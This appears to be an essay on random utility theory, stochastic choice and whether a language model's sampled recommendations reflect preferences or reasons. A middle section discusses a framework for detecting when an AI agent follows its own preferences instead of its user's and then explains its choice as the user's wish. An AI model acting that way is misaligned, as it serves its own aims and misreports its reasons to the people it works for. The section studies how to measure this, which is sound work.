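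Most noisy policies fail the condition. With four or more options, if all the Block–Marschak sums are strictly positive, more than one distribution over orderings fits. Turansick proves that, with complete data, the set of orderings that occur is unique only when the whole distribution is. Finding out which orderings occur is therefore no easier than also finding out how often each one does.

### Average preferences and free noise

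A policy might still have a steadier preference behind its varying orderings. To express this, we can write the utility of each option as a fixed part plus noise:

$$U(x) = v(x) + \varepsilon(x)$$

"The model prefers the train on the whole" would then mean that $v$ is higher for the train than for the plane. But if the noise can have any distribution, we can't infer anything about $v$ from the choices. Given any random utilities $U$ that reproduce the choice probabilities, we can pick any fixed scores $v$ and define the noise as $U - v$. The choices stay the same, even if the new scores reverse the order of the old ones.

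Requiring the noise to average zero does not help much, because a choice shows which option had the higher utility in that run but not by how much. In the original example, the model recommends the train over the plane with probability 0.7. Suppose the train's utility is 1 higher than the plane's in the runs that pick the train, and 1 lower in the other 30 percent. The train is then ahead by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. If the train's utility is instead 3 lower in the runs that pick the plane, the average difference is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, and the plane is ahead, even though the choice probabilities are the same. Either option can have the higher average utility unless one beats the other in every run.

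Noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every option fixes the order, but independence alone is not enough. In the numerical example, the two noise terms would still be independent if the plane's utility were constant and all the noise were in the train's.

### Assumptions that give a unique answer

The best-known way to recover a unique distribution uses lotteries as the options and assumes that every ordering follows expected utility, which values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that choice probabilities then determine the whole distribution of preferences. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) gives a short proof for money prizes. For example, suppose the prizes are 0, 10 and 20 dollars, and set the utility of the worst to 0 and the best to 1. Only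 the utility of 10 dollars, $u$, can then vary between runs. The policy chooses between 10 dollars for certain and a lottery that pays 20 dollars with probability $t$ and nothing otherwise. It takes the certain money when $u$ is greater than $t$, so the frequency of that choice at different values of $t$ gives the distribution of $u$.

With a fourth prize, two utilities vary, and we also need to know how they vary together. We can learn from choices between suitable lotteries how often any weighted sum of the two falls below any given value. These frequencies determine the joint distribution of the two utilities, by the Cramér–Wold theorem. This method works because, under expected utility, the same few utilities determine the choice from every menu of lotteries.

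This result assumes that expected utility is correct. The best-known failure of expected utility is the Allais paradox, in which many people's choice between two gambles changes when an outcome common to both is replaced with another. Lin finds that uniqueness still holds in a model of disappointment aversion, which adds one number for how differently a person weighs outcomes better and worse than the gamble's overall value. Uniqueness fails for the broader class of betweenness preferences, which require only that a mixture of two lotteries never be better or worse than both. Lin's counterexample, a geometric version of Fishburn's, exchanges the lower parts of two preferences. For weighted utility, in which each prize has a weight that adjusts its probability, the distribution is unique with three prizes but not with four or more.

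*Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2020), an earlier version of the work, shows that choice frequencies can fit random expected utility perfectly even when nobody in the population maximises expected utility. An analyst who assumed expected utility would recover exactly one distribution from such data, and it would be wrong about every person, or about every run if the choices came from a single policy. Recovering a unique distribution therefore does not show that the recovered preferences are the real ones.

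Other restrictions work without lotteries. Elchin Suleymanov proposed one in 2024 that requires the order within the top group of options to be independent of the order below it, once we know which options are in that group. In Fishburn's example, this gives each of the four orderings a probability of 1/4, so the coach ranks above the lift in half the runs that choose the train. For options with a natural order, such as cost, Caradonna and Turansick suggest allowing only orderings that line up consistently along that scale. In the example of the four groups of voters, their rule selects the distribution with no voters in the first two groups. But if the two cheapest policies swapped places in the cost ranking, the rule would select the opposite extreme, and the remark about the coach would change from false in every run that recommends the train to true in three fifths of them.

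Each of these two rules selects exactly one distribution for every set of choice probabilities that fits random utility. This is convenient, but it also means that no choice data could count against either rule. If nothing else supports the independence or the ordering, the choice of rule alone determines whether the stated reason counts as true.

An alternative is to rule out some orderings in advance. However, Chambers and Turansick (2024) show that if a model guarantees a unique answer, the fraction of all possible orderings it can allow falls rapidly towards zero as the number of options grows.

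Better data would be preferable to stronger assumptions. Someone who could ask the same draw of preferences to choose between train and plane, and then between coach and lift, would settle Fishburn's example, because on the first account whoever picks the train also picks the coach. Lin (2020) shows that, for weighted utility with three prizes, joint choices from three pairs of lotteries are enough to recover the distribution.

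This kind of data is hard to get from a language model. Two separate runs involve two separate draws. Asking both questions in one conversation may not help, because the first answer becomes part of the input for the second. A model that has just recommended the train might favour the coach to stay consistent, even if no single ordering produced both answers.

### Reading the logits

Unlike with human subjects, developers can read a language model's logits. If the recommendation is a single token, the logits give the choice probabilities exactly, including those of options too rare to turn up in a reasonable number of samples. This removes the statistical uncertainty but does not solve the identification problem, which remains even with unlimited data. At a known temperature, the logits and the probabilities carry the same information, except that adding a constant to every logit leaves the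 probabilities unchanged.

The logits look like utilities because softmax sampling is mathematically equivalent to choosing the option with the highest noisy utility. Suppose each option's score is its logit divided by the temperature, plus independent noise from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The probability that an option has the highest score is then exactly its softmax probability. Anyone who assumes this noise can recover the fixed part of utility from the choice probabilities, up to a constant.

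The utilities inferred from choice probabilities depend on the assumed noise. At a temperature of 1, a probability of 0.7 corresponds to a logit gap of 0.85, and a probability of 0.9 to a gap of 2.20, which is 2.6 times as large. With normally distributed noise, as in Thurstone's model, the gaps are 0.52 and 1.28 standard deviations of the difference in noise, a ratio of about 2.4. How much stronger one preference seems than another therefore depends partly on the assumed noise. With the lopsided noise in the earlier example, even the order can change.

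Logits don't reveal the distribution over orderings either. Turansick points out that with four or more options, choice probabilities that follow Luce's rule never have a unique random utility representation. In the simplest case, a policy gives equal logits to whichever of the four travel options are on the menu. Gumbel noise then makes all 24 orderings equally likely. But we could remove $xyzw$ and $yxwz$, double the probabilities of $xywz$ and $yxzw$, and leave the other twenty alone without changing any choice probability. Runs that ranked the train first and the plane second would then never rank the coach above the lift, whereas under Gumbel noise half of them do.

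Evidence from deeper inside the model, such as a computation that ranks the rejected options before the answer appears, could in principle settle questions that the logits leave open. It would be evidence about how the policy works as well as what it chooses.

### Separating an AI's preferences from its user's

An AI agent that chooses for someone else may give a reason about that person, such as "because you would prefer it". Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, asks when choice data can show whether the agent follows the user's preferences or its own. The model assumes that the user's choices follow Luce's rule with scores $u$, and that the AI would follow Luce's rule with its own scores $v$ if it acted for itself. On each occasion it follows the user with probability $\alpha$ and itself otherwise:

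$$\rho_{AI}(x, A) = \alpha\,\frac{u(x)}{\sum_{y \in A} u(y)} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{v(x)}{\sum_{y \in A} v(y)}$$

Suleymanov calls $\alpha$ "compliance" and the similarity of $u$ and $v$ "alignment". A highly compliant AI may choose almost exactly as its user would, even if its preferences are very different from the user's.

Each half of the mixture satisfies IIA, but the mixture itself violates it somewhere unless $\alpha$ is 0 or 1, or the two sets of scores are proportional. Within this model, a violation therefore reveals that a second set of preferences is influencing the choices. In Suleymanov's example with three options, which here can be train ($x$), plane ($y$) and coach ($z$), the probabilities include these:

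| | Train, from all three | Plane, from all three | Coach, from all three | Train, against plane only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 3/5 |
| AI, as observed | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 7/15 |
| AI's own preferences, as recovered | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

On the full menu the AI looks indifferent. The clue is that its odds of train to plane move from even to 7 to 8 when the coach is removed, while the user's stay at 3 to 2. To extract $\alpha$ from this, let $A$ be the full menu and $B$ the pair, and for any two choice functions $\rho$ and $\sigma$ define

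$$D(\rho, \sigma) = \rho(x, A)\,\sigma(y, B) - \rho(y, A)\,\sigma(x, B)$$

If $\rho$ follows Luce's rule, $D(\rho, \rho)$ is zero. Writing $H$ for the user, the formula for compliance is

$$\alpha = \frac{D(AI, AI)}{D(AI, H) + D(H, AI)}$$

It works because substituting the mixture into the numerator gives $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ times a quantity that depends only on the user's choices and the AI's own preferences, and the denominator reduces to $(1-\alpha)$ times the same quantity, so their ratio is $\alpha$. Here the numerator is 1/45 and the denominator is 2/45, so $\alpha$ is 1/2. Removing the user's half of the mixture from the observed probabilities gives the last row of the table, where the AI's own ranking is the reverse of the user's.

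Even when the preferences are fully recovered, we can give only a probability for which ones produced the choice in a single run. The AI follows the user's preferences and picks the train with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and it picks the train with probability 1/3 overall. If it says it chose the train because the user would prefer it, the chance that this explanation is true is therefore 3/4. If it gives the same explanation for choosing the coach, the chance is only 1/4.

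Suleymanov calls this case, in which an analyst sees both the user's choices and the AI's, the laboratory setting. If the two sets of choices are identical, no analysis can tell perfect compliance from perfect alignment, though a small drop in compliance might matter a great deal to the user if the AI is merely complying and not at all if it is aligned. In the field setting, the analyst sees only the AI's choices. With at least four options, an analyst who finds an IIA violation can still recover both sets of scores, apart from exceptional combinations of values, but can't tell which set is the user's and which is the AI's. In the paper's field example, $\alpha$, the share of runs in which the AI follows its user, is therefore either 3/4 or 1/4.

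All of this depends on the mixture being the right model. Consider a policy that represents nobody and chooses a car half the time, otherwise picking at random from the available near-identical buses. It violates IIA for the same reason as in the two-bus example. A mixture of two Luce rules, one with scores that strongly favour the car and one with scores that strongly favour the buses, can match its choices as closely as we like. An analyst who had only the choices might wrongly conclude that a user and an AI disagreed about cars.

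In the laboratory setting, the model's assumptions can be partly tested, because they imply that the formula gives the same $\alpha$ for every pair of options and menus that violates IIA. If it doesn't, either the assumption of Luce rules or the assumption of a fixed compliance rate is wrong.

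## What might the randomness in a policy be?

Choice probabilities often fit several distributions over preferences. They also don't determine what kind of process the randomness is, which affects whether a single recommendation has its own reason.

### Five sources of variation in one agent

Suppose an agent faces the same choice many times and takes the train seven times out of ten. Strzalecki (2018), in his *Mini-course on Stochastic Choice*, traces random choice to changes in an agent's utility, information or attention, and also covers deliberate randomization. A fifth possibility is that the agent makes errors in carrying out its choice.

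If the agent's tastes change, it may care most about cost on some days and speed on others, but it always picks the option it likes best that day. Each choice then has its own reason, and "because it is cheaper" is true only on the days when cost decided the choice.

The agent's tastes may instead stay the same while its information changes. Someone who always wants the quickest journey may hear about delays at the airport on one day and not on another. Her choice still has a motivating reason, which is what she believes, even if the report of delays is wrong.

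Attention can vary too. If the plane comes to mind in only three cases out of ten, an agent that always prefers the plane will still take the train in the other seven. In those seven cases, the explanation "I preferred the train to the plane" would be false. The agent may have had a reason to prefer the train to staying at home, but it had no reason for rejecting the plane, because it never considered flying.

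When the randomness comes from changing tastes, information or attention, the choice looks random only to an outsider. From the agent's point of view, nothing is left to chance by the time it chooses. Errors, however, can leave the outcome to chance even after the agent has decided. Suppose the agent always means to take the train, but 60 percent of the time its hand slips and hits the train or plane button with equal probability. It then gets the train 70 percent of the time, 40 percent by pressing the button it meant to press and 30 percent by luck. The plane choices and the lucky train choices, which are three sevenths of all train choices, have causes but no reasons.

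Finally, the randomness may be deliberate. A booking service that sent everyone by train would overcrowd the trains, so it might hold a lottery that sends 70 percent of travellers by train and the rest by plane. Avoiding overcrowding is a good reason for the split, but it applies equally to every traveller, so only the lottery explains why one traveller got the plane and her neighbour got the train.

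The softmax function is compatible with several of these accounts, because quite different assumptions lead to the same formula.

### Fixed scores plus noise

To see why adding Gumbel noise to the scores and taking the highest total reproduces softmax, it helps to turn the scores into waiting times. If $G$ is standard Gumbel noise, then $P(G \leq x) = \exp(-e^{-x})$, and it follows that $e^{-G}$ has an exponential distribution, like the waiting time for a radioactive atom to decay. For an option with logit $z_i$ at temperature $T$, the quantity

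$$e^{-(z_i/T + G_i)}$$

is then a waiting time with rate $e^{z_i/T}$. The highest noisy score corresponds to the shortest wait. When several independent clocks of this type are running, the probability that a given clock rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula.

In the travel example, the logit for "train" is 0.85 higher than the logit for "plane", and the temperature is 1. The train's clock has a rate of $e^{0.85}$, or about 7/3, and the plane's has a rate of 1, so the train's clock rings first with probability (7/3)/(7/3 + 1) = 0.7. In a particular run, the noise might be 0.2 for the train and 1.5 for the plane. The totals are then 1.05 and 1.5, so the policy recommends the plane.

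Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, asked whether noise other than Gumbel noise could reproduce Luce's rule. He considered models in which each option has a fixed score plus independent noise from one common distribution. For choices between pairs, some other distributions also reproduce the rule exactly, though he thought them "not at all appealing". If the model must also reproduce the rule for choices among three options, only Gumbel noise works.

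He also gave an intuitive reason for singling it out. Imagine that someone can choose a cup of coffee, a cup of tea or a glass of milk, and then that she can choose one drink from ten identical cups of coffee, ten of tea and ten glasses of milk. It seems reasonable that her probability of choosing coffee should stay the same. Among the models he considered, only those with Gumbel noise guarantee this. The highest of ten Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw, shifted upwards by a fixed amount, and the shift is equal for all three drinks. With normal noise, the highest of many draws varies less than a single draw does, so the drink with the best fixed score would win more often as the number of copies grew. (The red bus causes trouble for Luce's rule because it duplicates only one of the options.)

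Two different types of noise can give equivalent models for menus of up to three options, though Yellott suspected otherwise. *A note on equivalent Thurstone models* reports that he found counterexamples himself, and proves that for any number of options, some pair of noise distributions agrees on experiments of that size but not on experiments with one more option. The result for Gumbel noise still holds because Yellott proved it separately.

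Even so, the theorem can't show that a softmax policy contains Gumbel noise, because it assumes fixed scores and independent noise. It also doesn't settle what the noise would be. If the noise is part of what the agent wants in a given run, as with changing tastes, the option with the highest total is the best one in that run. If the noise only distorts the agent's reading of its fixed scores, the train is always better and every recommendation of the plane is a mistake.

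### A preference for spreading the probability

Softmax also follows from a model with no noisy scores at all. Suppose the agent chooses the probabilities themselves. It wants a high expected score, but it also values spread, measured by entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one option is certain and highest when all the options are equally likely. The agent chooses the probabilities that maximize

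$$\sum_i p_i z_i + T\,H(p)$$

With two options, let $p$ be the probability of the train and $d$ the gap between its score and the plane's. A small increase in $p$ raises the expected score at the rate $d$ and changes the entropy at the rate $-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. At the best value of $p$ the two effects cancel, so

$$d = T \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

With a gap of 0.85 and a temperature of 1, the probability of taking the train is again 0.7. If the plane's score is 0, the total is 1.20 at this probability, compared with 1.12 at even odds and 0.85 if the agent always takes the train.

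*Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2015) studies the general form of this model, in which the agent maximizes expected utility plus a nonlinear function of the probabilities. The extra term can represent a taste for variety, which would make the randomization deliberate. It can also represent the effort of avoiding mistakes. An agent may accept some mistakes when the options are close in value, which is a version of the account based on errors.

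In either version, the agent's scores favour the train by 0.85 in every run, including the runs that end in "plane". But under the Gumbel account with changing tastes, the plane is the better option in those runs. The traveller's two probabilities are the same in both cases.

### Costly attention

Another derivation starts from an agent with fixed tastes that doesn't know what the options are worth. It can study them before choosing, but studying is costly. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), Matějka and McKay show that the agent's best strategy leads to a generalized softmax formula. The cost of studying is $\lambda$ times the expected reduction in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, and

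$$P(i \mid v) = \frac{P^0_i\, e^{v_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j P^0_j\, e^{v_j/\lambda}}$$

Here $v_i$ is the true payoff of option $i$ in the actual situation. $P^0_i$ is the probability of choosing $i$ averaged over the situations the agent thinks it might be in, so it depends on the agent's prior beliefs.

For example, suppose the agent knows that one journey is better than the other by $0.85\lambda$, but not which one. If it initially thinks each is equally likely to be better, $P^0$ is one half for each, and the formula reduces to ordinary softmax. The agent takes the train 70 percent of the time when the train is better and 30 percent of the time when the plane is better. If it starts out 60 percent confident in the train, it takes the train 87.5 percent of the time when the train is better, and still 56 percent of the time when the plane is. If it starts out at least 70 percent confident, studying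 isn't worthwhile, and it always takes the train.

In both cases where the agent studies the options, when it chooses the train, it has become exactly 70 percent confident that the train is better. What it learned therefore gives it a reason for each choice, although that reason favors the worse option three times in ten. Such an agent also treats duplicates as a single option. If it knows that the red bus is the same as the blue one, adding the red bus does not make it less likely to drive.

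The operator can change a language model's temperature after the model has processed the prompt and computed its logits, so the temperature shouldn't be read as a measure of the effort that attention requires.

### The optimum of reward training

Language models have one more route to softmax, through training. Developers often start from a model trained to predict text and then train it further to produce outputs that earn a high reward, for example because people like them. A common precaution is to penalize the new policy $\pi$ for moving away from the original model, called the reference model. For a possible output $y$ with reward $r(y)$, training then tries to maximize

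$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets how much it counts. Splitting the logarithm gives $\beta$ times the entropy of $\pi$ plus the average of $\beta \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. This is the entropy problem again, with $\beta$ as the temperature and $r(y) + \beta \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ as the score, so the solution is

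$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The final probabilities depend on both the reference model and the reward, so different combinations of the two can produce the same 0.7. If the reference model recommended the train half the time, the train's reward must be $0.85\beta$ higher than the plane's. If it recommended the train only 20 percent of the time, the train's reward must be $2.23\beta$ higher. If it recommended the train 90 percent of the time, the plane's reward must be $1.35\beta$ higher. A policy that usually recommends the train could therefore be the result of training that made it recommend the plane more often.

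This makes it harder to interpret the logits as the policy's preferences. The reference model learned to predict text, so its 90 percent may reflect how often people writing about similar journeys recommended the train. That part of the variation would resemble differences between writers more than changes within one agent. The part that comes from the reward is closer to a preference, but training instilled it, and the formula holds only if training reaches the optimum, which real training generally doesn't. The formula also applies to whole outputs. Lowering the temperature token by token after training differs from lowering $\beta$, because the choice of an early token ignores how good the possible continuations are.

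The formula explains where the probabilities came from but not what happens in a single run. A policy trained to have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 could reason differently from run to run, or it could reason the same way each time and randomize only the last step.

### Do people randomize on purpose?

Under expected utility theory, an agent can't strictly prefer randomizing to choosing its best option. The value of a 70/30 mixture of train and plane is 0.7 times the value of the train plus 0.3 times the value of the plane, which can't be higher than the value of the better option. Mark Machina pointed out in 1985 that an agent with other preferences over lotteries may prefer a mixture to every option in it. Its choices would then be random even though its preferences never change.

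Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, David Dillenberger, Pietro Ortoleva and Gil Riella developed this idea in a 2019 paper, *Deliberately Stochastic*. In their model, the agent considers all the lotteries over the menu and picks its favourite. As a simplified example, suppose an agent can't decide how much price matters compared with speed, so it judges each lottery by the lower of its two average scores. The coach scores 3 for price and 0 for speed, the train scores 2 for both, and the plane scores 0 for price and 9 for speed. When only the coach and the train are available, the agent always takes the train, because any chance of the coach would lower the average speed score. When the plane is also available, the agent's best lottery is the coach with probability 3/4 and the plane with probability 1/4, which averages 2.25 on both scales.

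Adding the plane raised the probability of the coach from 0 to 3/4, which violates regularity. The coach and the plane complement each other, as two investments can when each does well in conditions that are bad for the other. Any reason given for choosing the coach in a particular run would have to mention the plane. "Because it is cheap" leaves out that the agent would never have taken the coach without a chance of something fast.

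Agranov and Ortoleva looked for this kind of behaviour experimentally in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015, published in a journal in 2017). Earlier experiments had spaced repeated questions apart, so people might have changed their minds in between or forgotten their first answer. Agranov and Ortoleva did this too, but they also asked the same question several times in a row and told participants beforehand that they would. According to their later overview, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022), 71 percent of participants gave different answers even to these consecutive repetitions. People who varied their answers in one setting also tended to do so in the other.

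Tastes and information seem unlikely to change between one question and its immediate repetition. Errors are a more plausible explanation, but if people made them at a constant rate, answers to easy questions would vary too, and almost all the variation occurred in questions where neither option was clearly better. Errors that become more common as the options get closer in value could explain this pattern. Among the hard questions, however, the gap in expected utility explained less than 2 percent of the variation in whether people changed their answers between distant repetitions, in an analysis of 78 participants. Deliberate randomization fits these results well, although the hard questions may not have differed enough to reveal a pattern of errors.

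Experiments that offer randomization as an option give more direct evidence. In *Ranges of Randomization* (2023), Agranov and Ortoleva gave people a list of questions in which one alternative stayed fixed and the other gradually improved. One example pitted a sure sum of money against an even chance of 20 dollars or nothing. In each question, people could take either alternative or randomize between them. Most chose to randomize in most of the questions, and over very wide ranges of values. The ranges should have been narrow if people wanted to randomize only when indifferent.

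Adeney disputes this interpretation in *Motivating Mixtures*, arguing that existing experiments could not separate the main explanations for why people choose mixtures, and reports a new experiment designed to do so. Stochastic choice was the main explanation. Only a small proportion of the observations pointed to convex risk preferences, under which people like a mixture for its own sake, or to incomplete preferences, under which they can't rank the options. If that is right, many people who select a mixture are making one more noisy choice rather than carrying out a settled wish to randomize. It seems safe to say that some people randomize on purpose, but how much ordinary variation in choice this explains is still disputed.

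### Mixed strategies and private reasons

In game theory, an agent may also randomize to be unpredictable. Suppose a train ticket costs 3 dollars and a passenger caught without one pays a fine of 10 dollars. Checking the ticket costs the inspector 2 dollars of effort, and she keeps any fine. If she always checked, the passenger would always pay, and checking would be pointless. If she never checked, he would never pay. In the only equilibrium, both use mixed strategies, meaning that they randomize. She checks with probability 0.3, which makes the expected fine equal to the fare, and he travels without a ticket with probability 0.2, which makes her expected income from checking equal to its cost.

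But the inspector and the passenger are then both indifferent. On any given day, the inspector expects to do equally well whether she checks or not, so she has no reason to check that day, and no reason of her own to check 30 percent of the time. The 30 percent rate is there to keep the passenger indifferent.

In 1973, John Harsanyi proposed a solution known as purification, in which each player's payoffs vary slightly from day to day and only that player knows their current values. Suppose the inspector's cost of checking is equally likely to be anywhere from 1.90 to 2.10 dollars, depending on how tired she is, and the passenger's dislike of paying varies between 2.90 and 3.10 in the same way. In equilibrium, the inspector checks whenever her cost is below about 1.96 dollars, which happens on 31 percent of days. The passenger travels without a ticket on about 20 percent of days. Neither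 tosses a coin, and each has a strict preference for what they do, except when the cost falls exactly on the threshold. As the daily variation shrinks towards zero, the frequencies approach 0.3 and 0.2. Harsanyi proved that mixed equilibria can be approximated like this in almost all games.

Purification gives each draw a private reason. On days when the inspector checks, she can truly say, "I checked because I wasn't very tired." But this reason is minor compared with the behaviour it decides, and it doesn't explain why she checks on 31 percent of days rather than 60. That frequency depends on the fare, the fine and the passenger. Good explanations of why she checked that day and of how often she checks would therefore cite entirely different things.

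Purification also doesn't show that people who mix have private reasons. A passenger could not distinguish an inspector who checks when she feels rested from one who consults a table of random digits every morning. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen ask whether people who randomize between lotteries also randomize in games, which would suggest that randomization is a stable personal trait. The 2022 overview reports that the desire to randomize is correlated across domains. This fits the inspector with the table somewhat better, since tiredness at work would not obviously affect choices between lotteries.

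### What could tell the readings apart

Choices from one menu can't distinguish these accounts, but choices from several menus may. If adding an option raises the probability of an existing one, violating regularity, then a fixed distribution of tastes can't explain the choices, but deliberate randomization and changing information still could. For example, an agent that always takes the train because checking the weather is too much trouble might start checking if offered a coach whose speed depends heavily on the weather. On clear days it would then discover that the plane is best, so adding the coach would raise the probability of the plane. Another test is to add a second, identical train. This should not affect an agent for whom attention takes effort, but it would raise the total probability of going by train if each ticket got its own independent noise.

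The agent's attitude to its future choices is more revealing, because it shows what the agent thinks its own variation is for. David Kreps gave a formal account in 1979 of why an agent that is unsure of its future tastes would want to keep its options open. The following table applies the idea to the travel example, with a score of 0.85 for the train, 0 for the plane and a temperature of 1. It compares three offers made in advance: a train ticket, a free choice between train and plane on the day, and a lottery held now that gives the train with probability 0.7. (The average value of the noise has been subtracted throughout.)

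| What the randomness is | Train ticket | Free choice on the day | 70/30 lottery now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing tastes (Gumbel noise is part of utility) | 0.85 | 1.20 | 0.59 |
| Deliberate randomization (entropy is valued) | 0.85 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Errors (Gumbel noise only distorts the choice) | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

All three agents take the train with probability 0.7 when they can choose freely. The agent with changing tastes wants to keep the choice open, because a lottery held now could assign it the plane on a day when it would prefer the train, or the reverse. The agent that values entropy is just as happy with the lottery. The agent that makes errors would give up something to have the plane removed, because it takes the plane only by mistake. An agent that expects to learn more before choosing would also want to keep the choice open.

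Someone could put offers like these to a language model, but its answers would be samples too, so a single answer would establish little. The model might also answer as a typical human traveller would, regardless of how it produces its own recommendations. With a language model, one could also examine the mechanism directly.

### Whose random numbers are they?

The mechanism is well understood at the last step. The network computes the logits, and a separate program called the decoder draws a token using a random number generator. One method draws a number between 0 and 1 and returns "train" if it is below 0.7. Another adds Gumbel noise to each logit and returns the token with the highest total. Both methods give the same probabilities, but they can return different tokens when someone replays the same random numbers under another prompt.

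The second method is a literal version of the Gumbel account, but it doesn't make the policy's tastes change between runs. The noise that puts the plane ahead in one run has nothing to do with speed or comfort, and the network has no access to it before the token appears. The inspector's tiredness could be her reason because it made checking less attractive to her and she could act on it. The decoder's noise meets neither condition. If only the final draw differed between runs, a model that explained its choice by saying it cared more about speed this time would be wrong.

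The random numbers arguably don't belong to the agent, since the operator can change the seed (the number that starts the generator) or replace the generator without altering the network. On this view, the agent is the network, its output is the whole distribution, and the draw happens to that output afterwards, rather like a slip of the hand. But a slip departs from what the agent intended, and a network that assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to two answers may not have intended either.

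However, a person who tosses a coin uses randomness from outside her head, and we still say that she randomized. The coin is part of how she acts because she decided to use it and accept the result. A language model would have a similar claim if there were some sign that its probabilities were shaped by the fact that outputs are drawn from them. Reward training on sampled outputs provides weak evidence of this, since it adjusts the probabilities according to what happens when the decoder draws from them. Training to predict text doesn't, because a probability of 0.7 is then just the best forecast of the next word. For the traveller, who receives only the final recommendation, the decoder is part of the policy because it is needed to produce that recommendation, but a random number can be part of the policy without being anyone's reason.

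When the model writes a chain of thought, the decoder's noise can have a different effect. In the earlier example, the three runs in ten that opened by discussing speed recommended the plane, and the rest recommended the train. A random draw picks the opening, and everything that follows depends on it, which is similar to a change in attention. If the written reasoning influences the answer, the fare can be a reason for the answer in a run that opens with price in a way that it isn't in a run about comfort. The model still has no comparable reason for opening with price.

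A tester can measure how much of the variation arises at each stage by stopping a run just before the answer and reading the probabilities at that point. If they are always close to 0 or 1, the reasoning almost fully determines the answer. If they are 0.7 and 0.3 after every chain of thought, all of the variation comes from the final draw. In a mixed case, the train's probability might be 0.9 after a discussion of price, comfort or emissions and 0.23 after a discussion of speed, which still gives about 0.7 overall. The variance of the recommendation (counting the train as 1 and the plane as 0) is then 0.21, of which about 0.09 comes from differences between the chains of thought and 0.12 from the final draw. More than half of the variation therefore arises after the reasoning ends, even though the topic discussed makes a large difference.

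## Do language models choose as if they had preferences?

Economists and psychologists have run these tests on language models. In most of the tests, cycles are fairly rare when the models choose between pairs of options. But the choices also depend on the order of the options, the wording of the prompt and which other options are available. In the most general tests, many of the choices don't fit any fixed mixture of preference orderings.

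### Portfolios and six measures of consistency

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios. In one menu, option A has an expected return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percent, and option B has an expected return of 12 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percent. Standard deviation measures how much the return varies, so B pays more on average but is riskier. The model had to answer with a single letter. For seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, they read the logits of the letters. For five commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they mostly estimated the probabilities from 20 to 50 samples per menu. They kept the temperature at 1 throughout.

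They also showed the menus a second time with the two portfolios swapped, because many models favour a particular letter or position. Suppose the logit for A exceeds the logit for B by 2 in the first layout and by 1 in the second. Half the difference between these gaps, 0.5, is the model's preference for the portfolio that started as A, and the other 1.5 of the first gap is the advantage of being listed as A. Most of their results use the corrected figure.

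Six indices measure how consistent the choices are. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the last column gives the range of the twelve models' averages.

| Index | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Probability of answering with one of the letters on the menu | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | How evenly the model splits its choices between two identical portfolios | 0.000 to 0.836 |
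| Monotonicity | Share of pairs in which the model favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | Share of cases in which the preference passes through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually turns into a better one | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Share of triples in which favouring $a$ over $b$ and $b$ over $c$ goes with favouring $a$ over $c$ | 0.857 to 1.000 |
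| IIA | How stable the odds between two portfolios are when a third, worse than both, joins the menu | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The models did worst on reflexivity and IIA. Nine of the twelve had a reflexivity index below 0.1, which means that one letter received more than 95 percent of the probability on average, although both letters stood for the same portfolio. If $d$ is the change in the log odds when the third portfolio joins, the IIA index is

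$$\frac{2}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

This equals 1 if the odds stay the same and 0.5 if they change by a factor of three. The average for Google's Gemma 4 31B is 0.122, which corresponds to a factor of about 15.

Choices that violate IIA can often still express preferences, as the example of the two buses showed. The violation is more serious here because the third portfolio has a lower return and a higher risk than either of the others. If the language model never chooses it, the probabilities of the other two still sum to one, so any change in their odds makes one of them more likely than before, which violates regularity. Suppose the two original portfolios start out equally likely and adding the third moves their odds to 3 to 1. This is consistent with a random utility model only if the language model chooses the third portfolio at least a third of the time. Buchanan and Foster report the odds but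 not the third portfolio's share. In pairwise choices, however, the open-weight models favoured the better portfolio by an average logit gap of 6.1, or odds of more than 400 to 1. A share of one third therefore seems unlikely for most of them, and the larger IIA violations are probably violations of regularity too.

### Reading the logits as utilities

Buchanan and Foster then fitted a utility function to the choices. If a portfolio has expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, both in percent, its utility is

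$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

A positive $\beta$ means the model is risk-averse. A second number, $\kappa$, converts differences in utility into differences in logits, so a large $\kappa$ makes the choices more predictable.

All twelve models came out risk averse, with $\beta$ ranging from about 0.003 for Alibaba's two Qwen 3 models to 0.011 for Mistral's Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one portfolio returns 12 percent with a standard deviation of 30 percent, and another returns 8 percent with a standard deviation of 20 percent. With position effects removed, the fitted values imply that Qwen 3 14B chooses the riskier portfolio 79 percent of the time and Ministral 44 percent.

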